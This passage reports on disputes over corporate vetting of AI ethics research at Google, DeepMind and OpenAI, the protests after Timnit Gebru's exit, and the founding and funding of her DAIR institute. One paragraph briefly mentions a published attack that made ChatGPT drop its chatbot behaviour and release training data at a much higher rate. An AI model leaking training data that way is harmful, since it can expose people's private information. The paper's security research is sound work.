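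In December 2021 DeepMind, an AI laboratory also owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, published "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models", which covers much the same subject as "Stochastic Parrots". Alphabet was evidently willing to let employees write about these risks, but the paper is weak evidence of what Google Research would have allowed in 2020. DeepMind was then separate from Google Research, and by late 2021 blocking such a paper would have revived a scandal.

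Google later merged its Brain laboratory into DeepMind, and critical papers continued to appear. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that gigabytes of training data could be recovered from openly available models. It also described a way to make ChatGPT stop responding in its usual chatbot style and release training data at 150 times the normal rate.

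However, a list of published papers can make a company look more permissive than it is. Carlini (2025) explained in *Career Update* that these papers existed only because of his willingness to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". A junior researcher, or one whose visa depended on the job, might well have given up.

### The reforms of 2021

In a recording of a February 2021 staff meeting heard by Reuters, Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said that teams were testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and guide its authors through review. Google would introduce it by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting. According to BusinessLIVE, Ghahramani told staff that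 the company had to get comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

These changes addressed the complaint that researchers could not predict what reviewers would object to, but did less about who made the decisions. Gebru had asked for a more transparent process, and Google promised clearer rules. However, a source at Google told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. By Gebru's account, product leaders had found her paper unacceptable.

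Carlini left for the rival company Anthropic in March 2025 and wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over the past several years. Carlini blamed DeepMind's leadership, praised the managers below it and kept the details private. This is one person's account, and a departing employee has reasons to justify leaving. But it closely matches the complaint from 2021 that scientific papers should not contain "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief".

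### Controls on publication since 2025

Weeks later the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Another summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), mentions that DeepMind embargoed certain papers for six months and required several approvals. A current researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today.

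Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy, since delaying a valuable method to keep it from competitors does not hide a danger from the public. Another part of the report is closer to the events of 2020. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models (summarised in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). If they are right, DeepMind had become stricter about the kind of paper it let Nasr and Carlini publish in 2023.

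OpenAI has faced similar complaints. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, once criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly faulted the company. Fortune (2024) recalled the episode when the policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on a Wired report.

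Wired's four sources claimed that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. According to CleanTechnica (2025), the company replied that it had only expanded the scope of its economic research. Unlike with Google's recommender paper, outsiders have no draft to compare with a published text, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI suppressed findings or chose other projects. Cunningham's departure makes the complaint more credible but does not show which happened.

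In August 2026 Google was also transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which raised fears about the team's access and independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. An earlier reorganisation, by contrast, had placed the Responsible AI team alongside the people who build models so that it could play a larger part in their work, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI consolidation continues as DeepMind takes the reins on generative models*. A team in global affairs may find it harder to see what the model builders are doing, but the transfer alone does not show that Google has restricted anyone's research.

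In November 2026, a dispute became public over what researchers may say outside their papers. Many employees at DeepMind's London laboratory had signed contracts that forbid them to disparage the company, and dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause. One told the Washington Post that the clause was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Such a clause could make edits to a paper harder to detect, since outsiders know about the 2020 changes largely because employees talked. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it does not hold former staff to the clause and has revised its contracts for new recruits, but researchers want it to amend the older contracts too.

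## The protests and the founding of DAIR

### Signatures, jobs and grants

The protests over Gebru's exit began the next day, when Google Walkout published an open letter. Signatories wanted Dean and the others involved to explain the decision about the paper, first to the Ethical AI team and then to the public. They also asked Google Research for an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom", Fortune (2020) reported. By late March 2021 nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people had signed, according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a reprint of a CNN story. Unlike the outsiders, the employees took some risk by signing, because they were criticising their employer in public, but there were too many of them for Google to punish easily.

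The Ethical AI team was more exposed, since it had only about a dozen members. On 16 December one of them, Alex Hanna, sent Pichai and other executives a list of demands on the team's behalf. Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, reported that the team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job than the one she had lost, remove Kacholia from the team's chain of command, and have Kacholia and Dean apologise to Gebru. The demands went well beyond one paper, since the team also insisted that its research be able to "contest the company's short-term interests".

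Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai the same month to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. KPBS (2021) reported that a group of senators cited Gebru's firing in June 2021 when they asked Google for an audit of its record on racial equity. Such letters attract publicity, but a company can answer them without changing anything.

Two engineers went further and resigned. David Baker, an engineering director who worked on user safety, left in January 2021 after 16 years. He wrote that Gebru's exit had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler", according to Reuters' *Two Google engineers resign over firing of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru* (2021). Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, quit soon afterwards over the company's treatment of Gebru and of April Curley, a Black diversity recruiter who had also left Google (KTVZ's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher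 Timnit Gebru’s exit*).

Samy Bengio's reasons for resigning in April 2021 are less clear. Gebru's exit had stunned him, and he left to join Apple after 14 years of AI work at Google. But Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021), in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*, reported that his farewell email mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell, and that Google had cut his responsibilities in February. He may have left because of the dismissals, his reduced role, or both.

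In December 2020 some academic AI researchers began refusing to review Google's papers until the company changed its position on Gebru, VentureBeat reported. Google was the world's largest contributor to AI research conferences, which rely on volunteer reviewers. VentureBeat did not count the refusals, and many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which makes it hard to boycott one company.

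Other researchers gave up Google funding. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, had applied for a Google grant in November 2020 to study how companies introduce software that detects emotions. He applied partly because he admired the Ethical AI team. When Google offered him $60,000 in March 2021, he declined "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell". A Google spokesperson told CNN that the company had made more than 6,500 research grants in 15 years and that nobody had refused one before. Stark's department was well funded, and he acknowledged that many researchers couldn't afford to do the same. Vijay Chidambaram, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would not seek more funding from the company until it made changes.

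FAccT, a conference Gebru had helped found, suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021. Google had sponsored the conference every year since it began in 2018. The organisers said that Gebru took no part in the decision. Mitchell was a programme co-chair. DeepMind, which Google's parent company also owned, remained a sponsor, according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*.

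In May 2021 Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, also stopped accepting sponsorship from Google. The Next Web (2021) reported that Google had given Queer in AI $20,000 and Widening NLP $15,000 over the previous year. Small groups probably find such sums hard to replace.

The controversy hurt Google's standing among researchers but not its finances. In 2020 Google and other Alphabet companies had paid $10,000 or $20,000 each to sponsor the largest AI conferences, and one, the International Conference on Machine Learning, said it was still open to Google's sponsorship in 2021. Dean admitted to CNET in May 2021 that the company had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. When an employee asked him at a staff meeting about outsiders who now read Google's papers with more scepticism, he answered that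 Google would regain their trust by continuing to publish good research, including on responsible AI.

### What Google conceded

Google's main organisational response came in February 2021, when it regrouped about 100 engineers from ten teams into a centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak, the executive who had asked Gebru for a copy of the paper. The Ethical AI team joined this centre. The move probably satisfied the demand about Kacholia, because the team had reported to her through Bengio. But it also put a small, critical group inside a much larger organisation, under a leader the group had not chosen. Simonite reported that Google played down the importance of Gebru and Mitchell's team and said that hundreds of its employees worked on responsible AI.

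Google also changed its diversity policy and research review, as Dean announced that month. It did not rehire Gebru, publish the findings of its inquiry or admit that blocking the paper was a mistake. Its concessions were mostly procedural, and it kept the power to decide what its researchers could publish.

### The argument for outside criticism

Many researchers concluded that critics of AI companies should work outside them. Meredith Whittaker had left Google in 2019 after clashing with managers over AI ethics and a Pentagon contract, and by 2021 was faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University. She told Simonite that Google's message to anyone who wanted to do critical research was, "We're not going to tolerate it". Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, said people had hoped that technology companies could partly regulate themselves, but that "true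 accountability needs to come from the outside". Mitchell had defended the paper by telling executives that publishing it would strengthen the case that Google could police itself.

Whittaker overstated the point, since Google went on publishing some critical work, including Carlini's papers on leaked training data. Raji's narrower claim, that insiders can do only so much to protect people, is easier to defend, because a company may tolerate criticism for years and still stop it when it becomes inconvenient.

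Critics also compared technology companies to the tobacco industry. In "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla argued that both industries had funded academics to look socially responsible, to influence universities and the questions researchers chose, and to find scholars who would be useful to them. According to VentureBeat, they found that nearly 60% of researchers at four prominent universities had taken money from major technology companies. This finding doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions.

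The comparison also complicates Raji's remedy, because Abdalla and Abdalla were writing about universities. A professor who relies on Google's grants works outside the company but still has a reason not to offend it. The comparison is weaker for Gebru's case, because tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on a known harm, whereas Google paid Gebru's team to document harms and then objected to one of the results.

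In April 2021, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed a milder remedy. They wanted company researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how, and corporate labs to set up whistleblower channels. Savannah Thais, a Princeton researcher who contributed to the paper, told Simonite that Gebru's firing had brought the subject into "a more mainstream conversation".

Disclosure would have helped readers of the paper on extracting training data, who could not have known that Google's lawyers had edited it. It would have helped less with "Stochastic Parrots", because a paper that a company blocks carries no disclosure statement. A list of reviewers also does not show what they changed. Readers would need the earlier draft or a summary of the edits to see that, and a company's lawyers would be reluctant to release either.

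The dispute at Google was about who the reviewers were, what they objected to and whether the authors could respond. Defenders of corporate research can reply that employers everywhere check what their staff publish because companies have trade secrets and legal obligations, and that a researcher who accepts a job at one accepts some review. This argument only answers people who object to all review.

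A better reply is that insiders can fix a product before it reaches the public. Gebru and Mitchell's team changed Gmail's suggested replies, which an outsider could have complained about only after their release. The New Republic argued that Google was not built to tolerate dissent, but it credited the team with contributing to several products, including a tool for reducing bias in machine-learning models. Companies that drive out such people lose this benefit too. One person who had worked on product changes with Gebru and Mitchell described to Simonite learning the most from the most critical voices.

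Outsiders also have less data, computing power and money. Jobs in AI ethics outside the large companies are scarcer and pay much less, especially for people without a doctorate in computer science. Missing information can contribute to errors, as it did in the 284-tonne emissions estimate, but how much it matters depends on the question. "Stochastic Parrots" relied on published studies, which outsiders can read too. But an outsider can't find out which faults a company discovered before releasing a product, or which warnings it ignored.

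### An institute outside the companies

Gebru wanted researchers to have an alternative to being paid by the Defense Department or Google. On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her exit, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021) reports that she wanted to show that an independent institution could work with different incentives, rather than fight "from the inside". "Distributed" refers to the staff, who can stay in their own communities instead of moving to Silicon Valley.

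DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as funders. *Corporate Ethics Counterbalance* gives $3 million in starting money from these four, while Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) gives $3.7 million and includes the Rockefeller Foundation, whose grant may explain the difference.

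DAIR began as a project of Code for Science and Society, a nonprofit that provides a legal home for smaller organisations and receives grants on their behalf. Gebru was executive director, and two academics, Safiya Noble and Ciira wa Maina, were advisers (Code for Science and Society's *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*). A nonprofit in this role normally has the final legal say over a project's spending, so DAIR did not fully govern itself at first. By 2025 the Ford Foundation listed DAIR itself as the recipient of its funding, which suggests that it had become a separate organisation.

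Gebru's former colleagues Hanna and Dylan Baker, a developer, left Google for DAIR, probably in February 2022. Hanna became DAIR's director of research. Some accounts date both moves to February 2023, but MIT Technology Review had already published a profile of Hanna's departure in October 2022.

### DAIR's research

One of DAIR's first projects examined the effects of apartheid on land use in South Africa. Raesetje Sefala, a research fellow, built a dataset from satellite images to track the segregation of neighbourhoods over time. In one poor, densely populated region, the analysis suggested that most of the vacant land had become housing for the wealthy between 2011 and 2017, Tech Brew reported. Gebru and Hanna discussed the project in *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, published in Communications of the ACM. Much of Sefala's contribution was a method for building the dataset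 rather than a new algorithm, and Gebru said that computer science venues rarely publish such work.

Another fellow, Milagros Miceli, studied people in Argentina and Bulgaria who label data for training AI. They worked from long, confusing and badly translated instructions. The workers in Bulgaria were Syrian refugees who mostly spoke Levantine Arabic, but they did the work in English. Miceli's findings suggest that the instructions are partly to blame for mistakes in labelled data, which companies tend to attribute to workers' carelessness. In 2024 DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin published a report in which data labellers and content moderators described exploitation by the technology industry.

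These projects show how DAIR works around its lack of access to companies. It can get satellite images from sources outside Google, and workers can describe their jobs without their employer releasing its records. The same approach would not reveal how a company tested an unreleased model. DAIR also has no authority to change products, which Gebru's old team at Google could sometimes do, so it has to persuade companies, lawmakers or the public to act on its findings.

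### Dependence on foundations

DAIR is independent of the companies it criticises in the sense that no Google manager can edit its papers, block them or fire their authors. But it still depends on its funders. Gebru acknowledged this at the start, writing in the Guardian that the leaders of big technology companies also "control big philanthropy". She wrote that antagonising a funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own.

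The terms of DAIR's grants reduce this danger. Gebru said that most of them were unrestricted, so foundations were not paying for particular studies and had less opportunity to influence the results. A foundation can still decline to renew its support without giving a reason. Gebru said in the same interview that she did not know how long the grants would last and wanted other sources of income.

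DAIR originally planned to earn some of that income by advising on AI ethics. This could have made it less dependent on foundations, but having technology companies as clients would have given it a new reason to be careful about criticising them. The plan does not seem to have got far, as DAIR says on its website that it lacks the capacity to offer services and is still working out whether it could provide any.

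Foundations therefore remained important. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* grant gave DAIR $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, DAIR also received $800,000 in 2025 for 22 months, again for general costs. Together they are worth about $1.15 million a year, enough to pay ten people $115,000 each with nothing left for computing, travel or rent. DAIR may have other donors, but at this scale it cannot replace the research groups inside large companies. The Ford grant has run out, so DAIR's future budget depends partly on whether Ford renews it.

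By 2026 DAIR had researchers, organisers and activists in North America, Europe and Africa. It was collecting data that marginalised groups could use to campaign for change, developing research practices that do not exploit the people studied, and proposing alternatives to current technology.

That September Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize often called the alternative Nobel, "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" (Right Livelihood, *2026 Announcement*, 2026). She was one of four laureates chosen from 200 nominations (ABC News, *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI*, 2026). The prize sum is one million kronor, or about €88,000 (Demokraatti, *Postimerkkikeräilijän säätiö palkitsi tekoälytutkijan*, 2026). Even if Gebru received all of it and gave it to DAIR, it would replace the Ford and MacArthur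 grants for only about a month.
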